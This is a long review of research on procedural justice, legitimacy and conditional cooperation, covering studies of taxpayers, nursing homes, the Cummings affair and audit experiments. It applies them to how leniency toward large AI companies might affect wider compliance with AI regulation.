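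Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, reanalysed the Scottish trial and ran five further experiments, mostly with people recruited online. His conclusions were more favourable to Tyler, as the effects in most of his tests matched the theory's predictions. Of the two parts of legitimacy, a felt duty to obey affected compliance with the law, while a sense that the police shared one's values affected willingness to cooperate with them. Fair treatment worked by giving people a sense of personal power rather than by strengthening their identity as members of the group, which counts against Lind and Tyler's group-value account.

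People who obey an authority out of fear can also appear to respect it. Dickson, Gordon and Huber's *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (2015) used a laboratory game to get around this problem. Participants played citizens who decided how much to contribute to a common fund. An "authority" could then pick one citizen to punish, and the others could help or hinder the authority. When they could see its decisions clearly, they were more willing to help an authority on a fixed salary than one that profited from the penalties, even after the researchers controlled for the citizens' own financial interest.

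Fear of punishment does not easily explain that difference, so the difference suggests a moral motive. It also suggests that a regulator that kept the fines it imposed might lose support even if every fine were deserved. But the game was played by strangers in a laboratory for small stakes, and helping an authority punish someone else differs from obeying it against one's own interest.

### When people wanted a different result

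People judge a decision by its result as well as by how fairly it was made. The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues compared the two influences in 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, participants read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to either give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. The researchers varied how the decision was made, for example by direct vote, representatives or experts, and recorded whether each participant got the result they wanted.

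Getting the preferred result affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. Among the procedures, a direct vote increased acceptance most, but it mattered little whether experts or elected representatives decided. In a final experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, on a local ban on begging, the result had a large effect and the procedure had no clear effect.

The result matters so much because it works in two ways. People accept a decision more readily when they like it, and they also think the procedure was fairer. If *a* is the effect of the procedure on perceived fairness, *b* the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, *c* the effect of a welcome result on perceived fairness and *d* its direct effect on acceptance, then:

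- total effect of the procedure = *a* × *b*
- total effect of a welcome result = *d* + (*c* × *b*)

Suppose a better procedure and a welcome result each raise perceived fairness by one point, and each point of fairness raises acceptance by half a point. The procedure then raises acceptance by half a point. If the result also raises acceptance by half a point directly, its total effect is one point. Researchers who surveyed only perceived fairness and acceptance would find the two closely linked, and might credit the procedure with an effect that came partly from the result.

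The Swedish experiments suggest that many people who want prosecutors to punish AI companies would reject a decision not to prosecute, even after a careful investigation, and would also conclude that the investigation had been unfair. Some might accept a carelessly conducted prosecution. The findings are not limited to selfish preferences, because Esaiasson and colleagues counted any result that people preferred as favorable, whatever their reason. They also cite research suggesting that procedure matters least to people with strong moral convictions about the result.

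People's moral views of an act can also affect how they see whoever punishes it. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports experiments in which people who approved of an act thought less of an authority that punished it, and their approval mattered more than the fairness of the procedure. Prosecutors who charged OpenAI over the 2026 intrusions might therefore lose the respect of people who think the company did nothing wrong.

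Fair procedures may still be useful despite the results of the Swedish experiments. The experiments measured acceptance of single decisions, while trust in an authority may build up over many. They also concerned collective decisions that affected the participants, such as a ban in their own town, so the results could differ for a decision about one distant company.

Regulators also have a moral reason not to use fair procedures merely to win acceptance. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) describes how Chicago's police chief wanted officers to treat people respectfully and explain each street stop, which he called "selling" it. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. Thacher objects that this improved how officers stopped people but left open when they should stop them. Milwaukee's police department also wanted more stops, but it told officers to prefer warnings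 to tickets and to avoid intrusive searches, because people's support for the department depended partly on what happened to them. An AI regulator could likewise become very good at explaining why it didn't bring cases when it should be bringing more of them.

### Nursing homes and taxpayers

The evidence closest to the regulation of AI companies comes from Australian nursing homes, which John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and colleagues began studying in the late 1980s. Government inspectors rated the homes against 31 standards, and the researchers interviewed 410 managers. They could therefore compare managers' views with the inspectors' ratings, whereas much research on policing relies on people's own reports of whether they broke the law.

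Managers who thought they were likely to be caught and punished were not much more compliant than others. Trust seemed to help. Homes whose managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy tended to do better at the next inspection, about two years later. Compliance improved after visits from teams that criticised failings openly but treated managers with respect. It fell after visits from teams that either humiliated managers or were merely tolerant. The respectful teams were not lenient, so the study does not support overlooking breaches to stay on good terms with a company.

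Makkai and Braithwaite found more mixed results when they tested separate elements of procedural justice in 1996. They also did not assign inspectors to homes at random, so other differences between the homes could explain some of the pattern.

In the late 1990s the Australian tax office decided that about 42,000 people had used investment schemes to avoid tax. It cancelled their deductions, some of them several years old, and demanded the tax with penalties and interest. Many refused to pay. The psychologist Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 of the investors and found that those who thought the office had acted fairly trusted it more, and that those who trusted it resisted less. Threats seemed to have made some investors more defiant. But Murphy surveyed them after the dispute had begun, so their resistance may also have affected how they remembered the office's treatment of them.

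Later work by Murphy, Tyler and Amy Curtis (2009) is relevant to Nagin and Telep's doubts about serious crime. Across surveys on tax, social security and policing, fair treatment was more strongly linked to compliance among people who questioned the law itself than among those who accepted it. If this holds for companies, fair treatment should matter most for firms that think AI regulation is misguided. The data are again correlational, but they fit the idea that people who already believe in a rule need less persuading by the official who enforces it.

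### Can a company feel fairly treated?

The people who run a company can feel respected or insulted, but the company itself cannot. In a nursing home, the same manager often met the inspectors, heard the criticism and decided what to change, so that manager's opinion was a reasonable stand-in for the organisation's. A large AI developer divides these jobs among lawyers who answer the regulator, executives who set budgets and release dates, and engineers who run the tests, and these people may hardly know one another.

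Whose perceptions matter depends on what the law requires. When a company must decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, the views of its lawyers and compliance staff probably matter most. Executives decide whether to delay a profitable model, and engineers often decide whether to stop a test at the first sign of trouble. If the law had required OpenAI to halt its tests after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July 2026, compliance would have depended largely on the staff who saw the alerts, who might never have dealt with a regulator.

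Technical staff would learn about the regulator mostly from colleagues and the news. A lawyer who thinks a request for documents is unreasonable may describe the whole agency as hostile, and engineers have few ways to check. An engineer may also think the regulator's questions are sensible but work for an executive who sees them as harassment. A regulator that wants its fairness to influence conduct therefore has reason to deal directly with technical staff and to publish explanations they can read for themselves.

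Even a company whose staff respect the regulator may break a rule if complying would mean losing its lead over a competitor. Executives answer to investors, who can replace them, while a driver deciding whether to speed faces no such pressure. This pressure weakens the comparison with individual taxpayers and probably makes penalties more important for large companies than the nursing home study suggests. But individual employees can resist or report a breach that their employer would prefer to hide, and they may be more likely to do so if they trust the authority to handle the report fairly.

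A national authority enforcing the AI Act could test some of this by randomly varying how it explains its requests to the many ordinary businesses that use AI, then comparing how promptly and fully they reply. There are too few of the largest developers for a similar experiment to be useful.

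## Why leniency towards the powerful could reduce everyone else's cooperation

A regulator that goes easy on a large AI company may have treated everyone else perfectly well. Still, a driver who has only ever had polite dealings with a parking warden might start parking on the yellow line after seeing councillors' cars there without tickets. The driver could have any of three reasons:

- weaker fear of punishment: the warden seems to write few tickets, so the risk looks small
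- weaker moral obligation: the driver no longer feels bound to obey a council that favours its own members
- conditional cooperation: the driver was willing to use the car park while most people did, and doesn't want to be the only one still walking

### Fear and duty

Economists usually start by explaining compliance as fear of punishment. Suppose a start-up would spend $30,000 to comply with an AI rule and thinks that breaking it carries a one-in-ten chance of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so complying is cheaper. If the start-up hears that a large company broke the rule without penalty and halves its estimate of the risk, the expected fine falls to $25,000 and breaking the rule becomes cheaper. But if the start-up thinks the regulator spared the large company because of its size and lawyers, it has no reason to expect the same treatment, and its fear of a fine might not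 fall at all.

News of how a regulator treated another company may not much change a firm's own fear of punishment. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) surveyed officials at 233 American facilities, in industries where the federal environmental regulator had recently publicised a penalty against another firm. Nearly nine in ten remembered a fine against some other company, but only 42% recognised the publicised case from their own industry. Officials who knew of more penalties generally did not think detection or punishment more likely. The survey was about penalties rather than leniency, but if news of a fine hardly raises fear, news that a company escaped one probably doesn't lower it much.

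Tyler's model emphasises a sense of duty as a motive. Some researchers have treated this sense of duty as a fixed trait that government policy cannot change. *Tax compliance as the result of a psychological tax* (2022) argues instead that taxpayers have a kind of psychological contract with the state, a fair exchange that officials can strengthen or damage by how they behave. On this view, a regulator that favours a rich company has broken its side of the contract, and other people may feel released from theirs, even if every other company still complies.

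The remedy depends on which motive for complying has weakened. Inspecting start-ups more often would make them more afraid of punishment, but it would not restore their sense of duty, and could weaken it further if the largest companies still escaped punishment.

### Contingent consent

Conditional cooperation is central to the work of the political scientist Margaret Levi, who has studied why people pay taxes and volunteer for wars. Governments can't watch everyone, so they need many people to comply without direct force. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), Levi argues that people feel obliged to obey a government they judge trustworthy. A trustworthy government keeps its promises, follows procedures that are fair by local standards, and can and will punish free-riders, who benefit from other people's compliance without complying themselves.

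Levi uses the term *contingent consent* for cooperation with a request that people could refuse, such as a call for army volunteers. *Quasi-voluntary compliance* is Levi's term for doing what the law requires out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation, such as paying a tax that one could probably evade.

Broken promises can make citizens less willing to cooperate with their government. In the two world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers, but very few French speakers did. The federal government had broken promises of bilingual education, and French speakers reasonably feared that they would get their orders in English, which some of them did not understand. Levi (1997) argues in *The Contingencies of Consent* that people who were willing to contribute also become less willing when they discover that others are not contributing. In *Behavioural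 Responses to Unfair Institutions*, Columbus, Feld and colleagues (2023) report an online game in which participants complied more in the last round if more of their group had complied in the first.

The 2019 chapter predicts how people will behave according to what they think of their government:

1. People who think it neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion.
2. People who think it trustworthy comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too.
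3. People who think it both trustworthy and legitimate comply without coercion, whatever others do.

If this is right, visible leniency should mainly affect people who trust the government but have no deeper belief in its right to rule. A regulator whose authority most people accept could survive a few bad cases. Repeated leniency is more dangerous, because failing to punish free-riders is evidence that a government is untrustworthy. Some people might then comply only when coerced. Levi concedes that researchers could hardly test these predictions by varying people's beliefs in an experiment.

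In Zócalo Public Square's interview *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Levi puts the motive more bluntly: "no one wants to be a sucker". Levi gives the example of Australia, where after the protests of the 1970s the government had to rebuild the tax system to make it fairer and then ensure that everyone paid. Levi adds that feeling like a sucker has serious effects whether or not the feeling is justified.

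Thornton and colleagues recount a similar idea from Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of people would comply with any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the authorities caught and punished the 5%.

### A worked example of a tipping point

The sociologist Mark Granovetter provided a way to model such behaviour in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will join in. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person acts alone, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join in. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first person would act, although the two crowds are almost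 identical.

The same approach can show how leniency might undermine compliance. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose 100 parties must follow a rule. Twenty always comply and 20 never do. The other 60 comply if perceived compliance exceeds their personal threshold, and these thresholds run evenly from 30 to 60. If *x* parties comply now, and visible exemptions make compliance look lower than it is by *d*, then the number complying in the next period is:

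20 + 60 × (*x* − *d* − 30) / 30

The fraction (*x* − *d* − 30) / 30 is the share of the 60 who comply, so it cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Initially, 80 parties comply, all except the 20 who never do. If *d* is 20, perceived compliance is 60, which is just enough to keep the most reluctant of them complying. If *d* is 21, perceived compliance is 59 and two parties drop out. Perceived compliance then falls to 57, so four more drop out, followed by eight, 16 and 30, which leaves 20 complying. The losses double at first because the 60 thresholds cover only 30 points, so each party that drops out lowers perceived compliance by one point, which makes two more drop out.

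Exemptions make compliance more fragile before they reduce it. Without exemptions, compliance would recover from any shock that left it above 40, but exemptions raise this tipping point to 40 + 2*d*. The tipping point is therefore 60 if *d* is 10, and if *d* is 20 it reaches 80, the current level of compliance, which leaves no margin. A regulator that counted only how many parties complied would miss this change, because the count would be 80 in each case.

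Delay also makes compliance harder to restore. If the regulator ended the exemptions while 50 parties still complied, and everyone noticed, compliance would return to 80 within two periods. Once compliance had fallen to 20, ending the exemptions would not raise it, because even the most willing of the 60 need to see about 30 others complying. The regulator would first have to bring in more than 20 parties by other means, such as penalties.

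The speed of the collapse depends on how closely the thresholds are bunched. If they ran evenly from 0 to 60, only one party would stop complying each period when *d* is 21, and compliance would take 60 periods to fall to 20. The exact cutoff between 20 and 21 also matters little, because Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes outcomes less sensitive to the precise mix of thresholds. In this example, one random lapse when *d* is 20 would start the same collapse.

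The example leaves out fear of punishment and assumes that everyone has the same impression of how many others comply. Its most doubtful assumption is the size of *d*. Exempting one company out of 100 parties lowers actual compliance by at most one. To lower perceived compliance by 21, the exemption would have to persuade people that many others were escaping too. A single famous case might do that, but probably wouldn't. Bowles's version doesn't need people to infer this, because his 75% care about whether the authorities punish cheats, not about how many people comply.

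### Why exempting elites can make cooperation less valuable

Exempting the powerful can weaken cooperation even if nobody resents the exemption. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) show this with a model of a large society in which a fraction α of people are elites and the rest are ordinary. In every period, each person chooses how much effort to make, and everyone can see what everyone else chose. "Effort" means any behaviour that benefits others but burdens the person who does it, such as helping to defend the country or refraining from theft.

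If each ordinary person makes effort *x* and each member of the elite makes effort *y*, everyone receives the same benefit, *B*:

*B* = (1 − α) *f*<sub>N</sub>(*x*) + α *f*<sub>E</sub>(*y*)

The functions *f*<sub>N</sub> and *f*<sub>E</sub> convert the effort of ordinary people and elites into benefits, with diminishing returns. Each person would prefer to let others do the work, but has two reasons not to. The "carrot" is future cooperation, which a shirker loses. The "stick" is punishment by the state, which costs an ordinary person *g* and a member of the elite ρ*g*. If ρ is 0, elites are above the law, and if ρ is 1, they face the same punishment as everyone else. People will make an effort only if it costs them no more than shirking would:

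- for ordinary people, *x* ≤ δ*B* + *g*
- for elites, *y* ≤ δ*B* + ρ*g*

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the future.

Elites who are above the law face no stick, so the state cannot get as much effort from them. If they make less effort, *B* falls, and an ordinary person has less to lose by shirking. Ordinary people therefore make less effort too, even if they don't feel insulted or think the law unjust. Suppose AI developers share reports of security flaws and shut out any developer that doesn't contribute. If the largest companies could withhold their reports without penalty, the shared reports would be less useful, and a start-up would have less reason to fear being shut out.

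Elites may therefore gain by giving up their own exemption. They choose full equality if this condition holds at the levels of effort that full equality would produce:

α *f*<sub>E</sub>′(*y*) + δ(1 − α) *f*<sub>N</sub>′(*x*) ≥ 1

The marks after *f*<sub>E</sub> and *f*<sub>N</sub> denote marginal returns, the extra benefit from one more unit of effort. The 1 is what a member of the elite gives up by making that unit of effort. The first term is what that person gains directly when all elites make the extra effort, and the second is what they gain from the extra effort this prompts from ordinary people. Elites accept full equality when the two gains together are at least as large as what they give up.

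Suppose elites are a fifth of the population, δ is 0.9, and the marginal return is 2 for elites and 1 for ordinary people. The left side is then 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12, so elites prefer full equality. If δ were 0.5 instead, the left side would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and elites would keep at least some of their privileges. Elites need the law even when equality benefits them, because each would still rather shirk while the others worked.

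Elites find equality more attractive when the state can no longer punish ordinary people so harshly, because they must then rely more on rewards. They also find it more attractive when extra effort is worth more, as in a national emergency. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Japan, which an American fleet forced to open to trade in 1853–54. Japan's leaders later disarmed the samurai, the warrior class, and abolished many legal privileges, although they faced little pressure from commoners.

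The model fits AI regulation only loosely. Its elites choose the law for themselves, whereas AI companies can only lobby for the laws they want. It also assumes that everyone can see everyone's effort, while AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own safety work. In the model, ordinary people will work hard even though elites are exempt, if *g* is large enough. This has the uncomfortable implication that a regulator could spare the largest companies and still get small ones to comply by punishing them severely.

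Levi's theory predicts that some people would cooperate less if they wrongly thought OpenAI had escaped the law. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, nobody can make that mistake, and cooperation falls only if the powerful actually contribute less.

### What withdrawing consent would mean for AI

Ordinary citizens have few duties under AI law that they could refuse to perform, whereas taxpayers can withhold money and young men can refuse to enlist. According to Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, people who distrust an institution are more likely to protest, to refuse to comply, and to withdraw support from the politicians they hold responsible. Citizens who distrust an AI regulator would therefore mostly have to protest or change how they vote. They might oppose giving the regulator new powers if they expect it to use them only against small firms, or refuse to bear the costs of regulation.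 They might also not bother to report harm caused by a large company's AI system.

A sudden collapse like the one in the threshold example seems less likely among citizens. Someone who pays tax while others evade it loses money, but someone who supports a stronger regulator loses nothing when the neighbours oppose it. If the government raises taxes to pay for inspectors, supporters and opponents both have to pay.

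Protest is also hard to interpret. Levi notes that many Americans who protested against the Vietnam War had general confidence in their government and supported many of its programmes. People angry about leniency towards OpenAI may want stricter laws, so researchers would need to find out what protesters were demanding before counting a protest as a withdrawal of consent.

Smaller developers fit the models better because they have costly legal duties, such as the EU's documentation and copyright requirements. Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of penalties reassures law-abiding firms that competitors cannot gain an advantage by cheating. About 70% of the facilities in their survey had fewer than 100 employees. When interviewers revealed the penalty in the publicised case, 85% of respondents thought it reasonable, and most of the others thought it too lenient. If businesses want to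 see violators punished, leniency could make them feel foolish for complying.

However, a start-up will probably compare itself first with rivals of its own size. It may not compete with OpenAI at all, and may even be a customer. If a large developer escapes a duty that applies only to large developers, the start-up's duties have not changed. The start-up has a stronger reason to stop complying if a large company breaks a rule that binds them both, such as the one on copyright, and uses the savings to undercut the start-up's prices.

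Conditional cooperation may matter most among the largest developers. If only five companies had the heaviest duties, exempting one could lower actual compliance by a fifth, so the other four might cooperate less even if they judged each other's compliance accurately. They would have to decide whether to keep paying for safety tests that a rival could skip. In a group that small, the outcome might depend on one or two chief executives.

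## What studies find when the powerful are seen to escape the rules

In theory, people might cooperate less with an authority that is lenient towards the powerful, for several reasons, though there are also several reasons why one famous case might not matter. The most closely studied real case is from Britain in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The Cummings affair and confidence in government

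On 22 May 2020 two newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had driven more than 250 miles to his parents' property in Durham during lockdown. His wife, who had suspected Covid-19, and their child went with him. While there he drove them to the town of Barnard Castle and back, which he said was to test whether he was fit to drive. Durham police said that the Barnard Castle trip might have broken the rules but took no action, and Johnson kept him in his job.

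Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. Participants rated their confidence in their government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. In England, confidence started to fall on 22 May and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings defended himself on television. It had not recovered by mid-June.

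The researchers made two comparisons to check whether the public had become more pessimistic generally. People in Scotland and Wales showed no similar fall in confidence in their own devolved governments. Confidence in the health service and in access to food and medicine also held up.

Scotland may be an imperfect comparison. *Political Scandals and Vertical contagion* reports that Partygate, a later scandal over gatherings in Downing Street during lockdowns, lowered trust in UK politicians but raised trust in Scottish ones. If the Cummings scandal also made the Scottish and Welsh governments look better by contrast, the gap between the nations would overstate the damage in England. But the finding on confidence is fairly solid, because the sudden fall within England doesn't depend on that comparison.

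People may not have been reacting to Cummings alone. Robert Dingwall, a sociologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, thought the affair might have been a "last straw" after earlier breaches by other public figures. Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, had resigned in April after two trips to her second home. Dingwall doubted that her case had done as much harm, partly because the response was decisive. If he is right, people objected less to the breach than to the lack of consequences, which is also the complaint about AI companies. The analysis by Fancourt and colleagues cannot test this, because it starts nearly three weeks after Calderwood resigned.

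### Did people stop following the rules?

The evidence that people obeyed the rules less is much weaker. Fancourt and colleagues found that adherence to the guidelines was already declining before the story broke, and that the difference in adherence between England and the other two nations then grew. But England had started to relax its lockdown in mid-May, while Scotland and Wales had not, so people in England had another reason to change their behaviour.

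Data from mobile phones have the same problem. Calcea (2020), in *Has there been a “Cummings effect“ on lockdown compliance?*, reports that requests for driving directions rose from 55% of their pre-pandemic level on 13 May to 72% on 22 May, the day the newspapers published the story. Visits to parks reached 236% of their usual level on 25 May, but that was a public holiday during some of the hottest weather of the year. *Compliance with the first UK covid-19 lockdown* describes non-compliance rising steadily from the end of March, along with the temperature, and jumping when Johnson announced his plan for reopening on 10 May. Anyone who compared only the weeks before and after the story would blame Cummings for a trend that had already begun.

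Edward Cartwright and Jonathan Rose asked 1,001 people on 20 May and another 200 on 27 May whether they had broken lockdown rules. De Montfort University's *Fewer people following lockdown guidance since Dominic Cummings story broke* reports that the share who said they had gone against the guidance because they disagreed with it rose from about 4% to 9%. The rise is statistically significant, but 9% of the second group is only 18 people, and the true figure for 27 May could plausibly be from 5% to 13%.

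The university's headline also overstates the data. Cartwright and Rose acknowledge in The Conversation's *We asked people if they were breaking lockdown rules before and after* that people may have become more willing to admit old breaches, rather than more likely to commit new ones. They argue that this would be harmful too, because people who hear others defend their rule-breaking may feel less bound by the rules.

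YouGov asked people who said they were following the rules less strictly for their main reason. About a third of them, or 7% of the public, mentioned Cummings. Some may have been using him as an excuse. The share of people who thought the situation was improving had also risen from 58% to 76% in two weeks, which would probably make people less careful.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the official report on how politicians handled the pandemic, concluded that such incidents undermined public confidence and "significantly increased the risk" of people not following the rules. It cites the confidence study and a YouGov poll taken after Partygate, in which 46% of people said they were unlikely to follow any restrictions over Christmas 2021. Of those, 21% gave the government's own rule-breaking as the reason. They made up about a tenth of everyone polled, and they were describing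 what they expected to do. The inquiry's claim about confidence therefore has much better support than its claim about behaviour.

### Anger and cynicism

Not everyone who disapproved of Cummings's actions said they felt angry. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed just over 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Nearly all had heard the story, and of those, 84% thought his actions unjustified and 68% said they felt angry.

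The researchers found that people who thought it was fine to bend the rules when they needed to were less likely to keep their distance from others and less willing to cooperate with contact tracers. This cynicism was at least as closely related to behaviour as any other factor in the study, including worry about catching the virus. It was also strongly associated with the belief that people in power bend the rules. Angry people, however, were more likely to keep their distance and less likely to think bending the rules was acceptable.

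Although 84% of people surveyed agreed that people in power bend the rules, only 16% said it was all right to do so themselves. *Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* offers an explanation. People who see a leader as one of their own may take the leader's behaviour as a guide to what is normal, while people who see the leader as an outsider may treat it as an example of what not to do.

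The results are provisional. Compliance may have caused the anger rather than the reverse, since the people who had given up most to follow the rules had the most reason to be angry. There was also little variation to explain, because between 90% and 96% of participants said they often or very often kept their distance in each situation the researchers asked about. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that people who are furious about leniency are about to stop cooperating.

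### An experiment with biased audits

A laboratory experiment can separate the effects of unfair enforcement from those of outside influences such as the weather and the news. Columbus and colleagues recruited 1,038 people in Britain to play an online game in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player received 10 points and divided them between a private account and a group account. The researchers tripled the points in the group account and shared them equally among the six players, so each point a player contributed benefited the group but returned only half a point to that player. A rule required everyone to contribute at least five points.

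In most groups, the researchers randomly labelled three players "red" and three "blue". They then varied the chance of an audit, and everyone knew the odds. A player caught giving too little paid a fine of twice the shortfall.

| Groups | Chance of an audit each round | Decisions that met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No colours, no audits | none | 77% |
| Colours, no audits | none | 80% |
| Colours, fair audits | 20% for everyone | 88% |
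| Colours, biased audits | 30% for red, 10% for blue | 84% |

Fair audits clearly raised compliance above the level without audits, but biased audits did not. The most relevant comparison here is between fair and biased audits, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052) and was not among the 23 predictions the researchers registered in advance. None of their planned tests found that biased audits reduced average contributions, changed players' views of what people ought to give, or made players trust each other less. The abstract's unqualified claim that biased institutions reduce compliance is too strong.

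Players gained half a point for each point they held back. With a fine of two points for each missing point, the expected penalty was 0.6 points for a red player and 0.2 for a blue player, who was favoured. Purely selfish players would therefore have complied if they were red and cheated if they were blue. In fact, both groups mostly complied. Red players met the rule in 86% of their decisions and blue players in 82%, a gap that could be due to chance.

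If bias lowered compliance at all, it was by about four percentage points. Having one more group member who obeyed the rule in the first round made about as much difference to compliance in the last round. This suggests that leniency would do more harm by leading others to visibly stop complying than by seeming unfair. However, the game may understate how much people resent real favouritism, because the blue players were not rich or powerful and had done nothing to get their advantage.

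### Does one injustice weaken obedience to other laws?

Leniency might also make people less willing to obey laws unrelated to the original case. *Flouting the Law* (Nadler, 2005) calls this the *flouting thesis* and tests it in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 98 students read newspaper stories about laws on property seizure, income tax and landlords' searches of tenants' homes. Half read versions that made the laws seem unjust. In what they believed was a separate study, the students then estimated how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as parking illegally or copying software. Those who had read about unjust laws gave higher estimates overall. The difference was moderate, at 0.41 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen student from that group would score higher than one from the other about 61 times in 100. But the students reported their intentions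 minutes after reading the stories, and nobody checked what they did later.

The other two experiments are closer to the complaint about AI companies because they concern someone who escapes punishment. Participants learned about David Cash, an 18-year-old who saw his friend restrain a young girl in a Nevada casino and walked away. The friend murdered her. Some participants read that Cash later spent a year in prison, and others that he was not punished. The second version is true, because Nevada law did not then require witnesses to report such a crime. As with the AI intrusions, many people thought the conduct deserved punishment, but the criminal law did not clearly cover it.

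Participants then acted as jurors in an unrelated case. A homeless man had stolen a shopping cart, and because of his earlier convictions, a guilty verdict meant life in prison without parole. The evidence was undisputed and the judge told jurors to apply the law regardless of their sympathies, so acquitting him meant defying the law.

The outcome of Cash's case made no overall difference to the verdicts of the 228 students who served as jurors. They acquitted the homeless man 43% of the time if Cash had escaped punishment and 41% if he had not. Women acquitted more often when Cash had escaped punishment and men when he had not, a pattern that Nadler had not predicted.

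Nadler repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, some of whom read nothing about Cash. This time 39% acquitted after reading about the unjust outcome, 24% after reading nothing and 16% after reading about the just outcome. The three groups differed significantly overall, but neither group that read about Cash differed significantly from the group that read nothing. Jurors also rated the man's guilt on a seven-point scale, a finer measure, and these ratings differed significantly between those who read the unjust version and those who read nothing. The unjust outcome probably had some effect, but one significant result and one non-significant result are a weak basis for a general theory.

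The acquittals may also reflect a wish for equal treatment rather than disrespect for law. A juror who has just read that Cash went free might think it intolerable to imprison a homeless man for life over a shopping cart. If the public reacted to AI enforcement in the same way, leniency towards OpenAI might make jurors reluctant to convict a hobbyist whose agent had broken into a server, without making them more likely to break the law themselves.

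Mexico provides better evidence that misconduct by the powerful can affect unrelated behaviour. *The Power of Example* (2021), by the economist Nicolás Ajzenman, compared the timing of federal audits that exposed corrupt local officials with records of suspected cheating in national school tests. Cheating by secondary school students rose after an audit revealed corruption in their municipality, and stayed higher for more than a year. This evidence is stronger because it records actual conduct on a large scale, in a setting unrelated to public spending. But the students learned that officials had stolen, not that an enforcer had let someone off, and the study does not separate officials who escaped punishment from those who did not.

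### Taxpayers and companies

Tax offers a closer comparison, since rich people and large companies often pay less than the public thinks they should. Some of the best evidence concerns offenders who did not escape. Germans who had hidden income could avoid prosecution by confessing before they were caught. Marcel Garz and Verena Pagels found in *Cautionary Tales* (2018) that more people confessed when the media covered celebrities accused of tax evasion. The most prominent was Uli Hoeness, president of the football club Bayern Munich, who went to prison in 2014. People probably confessed more out of fear than out of renewed faith in the system.

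Nadler describes a 1988 American survey in which Karyl Kinsey asked taxpayers about the experiences of their friends, neighbours and colleagues with the tax agency. Those who had heard of someone paying more than they owed thought the tax laws less fair and were more inclined to cheat in future. The stories were about harsh treatment rather than leniency, and people who already meant to cheat may have been readier to believe them. Neither study shows how ordinary taxpayers respond when a large company avoids tax and nothing happens to it.

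British law required companies to publish a full list of their subsidiaries, which helps outsiders spot the use of tax havens, but nobody enforced the rule. In 2010 the charity ActionAid found that about half of the 100 largest companies on the London stock exchange had not published a full list. Scott Dyreng, Jeffrey Hoopes and Jaron Wilde found in *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (2016) that these companies published their lists under pressure from ActionAid, and afterwards avoided less tax than other large companies did. Each company may have ignored the rule because it saw others do so, or because the lists were a nuisance to compile. Publicity worked partly because anyone could see that a list was missing, whereas outsiders can rarely see whether an AI developer has skipped a safety test.

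Researchers know more about how firms react when a regulator does punish one of them. In the survey by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, news of penalties did little to make managers more afraid, but 63% said their firm had taken some compliance action after hearing of a case. Studies of actual violations find large effects. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward examined water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds, and most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined.

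Publicizing a penalty adds to its effect. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began to issue press releases about penalties above a certain size. Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, inspectors found far fewer violations at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections would.

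These results are consistent if a penalty reminds managers to check their own procedures, as Thornton and colleagues suggest, without making them feel much more threatened. They also mean that a regulator that settles quietly with a large AI company gives up considerable influence over other companies. But leniency does not necessarily have the opposite effect to punishment, because trade newspapers and lawyers spread news of a fine, while a decision to do nothing often goes unnoticed.

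### Does punishing the powerful restore trust?

If leniency damages trust, prosecuting a powerful offender might repair it. But a prosecution also tells people about wrongdoing they may not have suspected.

China is an important test, because President Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption has punished very senior officials. In *How Corruption Investigations Undermine Regime Support* (2022), Yuhua Wang and Bruce Dickson compared national surveys from before and after the campaign began. Support for the regime fell more in places where investigators had pursued more cases. They argue that the investigations persuaded people that officials were more corrupt than they had thought. But places with many investigations may have differed in other ways, and people in China may hesitate to criticise the regime in a survey.

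In another study in China, *What Makes Anticorruption Punishment Popular?* (2022), Lily Tsai, Minh Trinh and Shiyao Liu asked people to choose between imaginary local officials with different records. People preferred officials who punished corrupt subordinates, apparently because it suggested good moral character. The two findings are compatible, because someone can admire the official who punishes corruption while thinking worse of the government that employed so many corrupt people.

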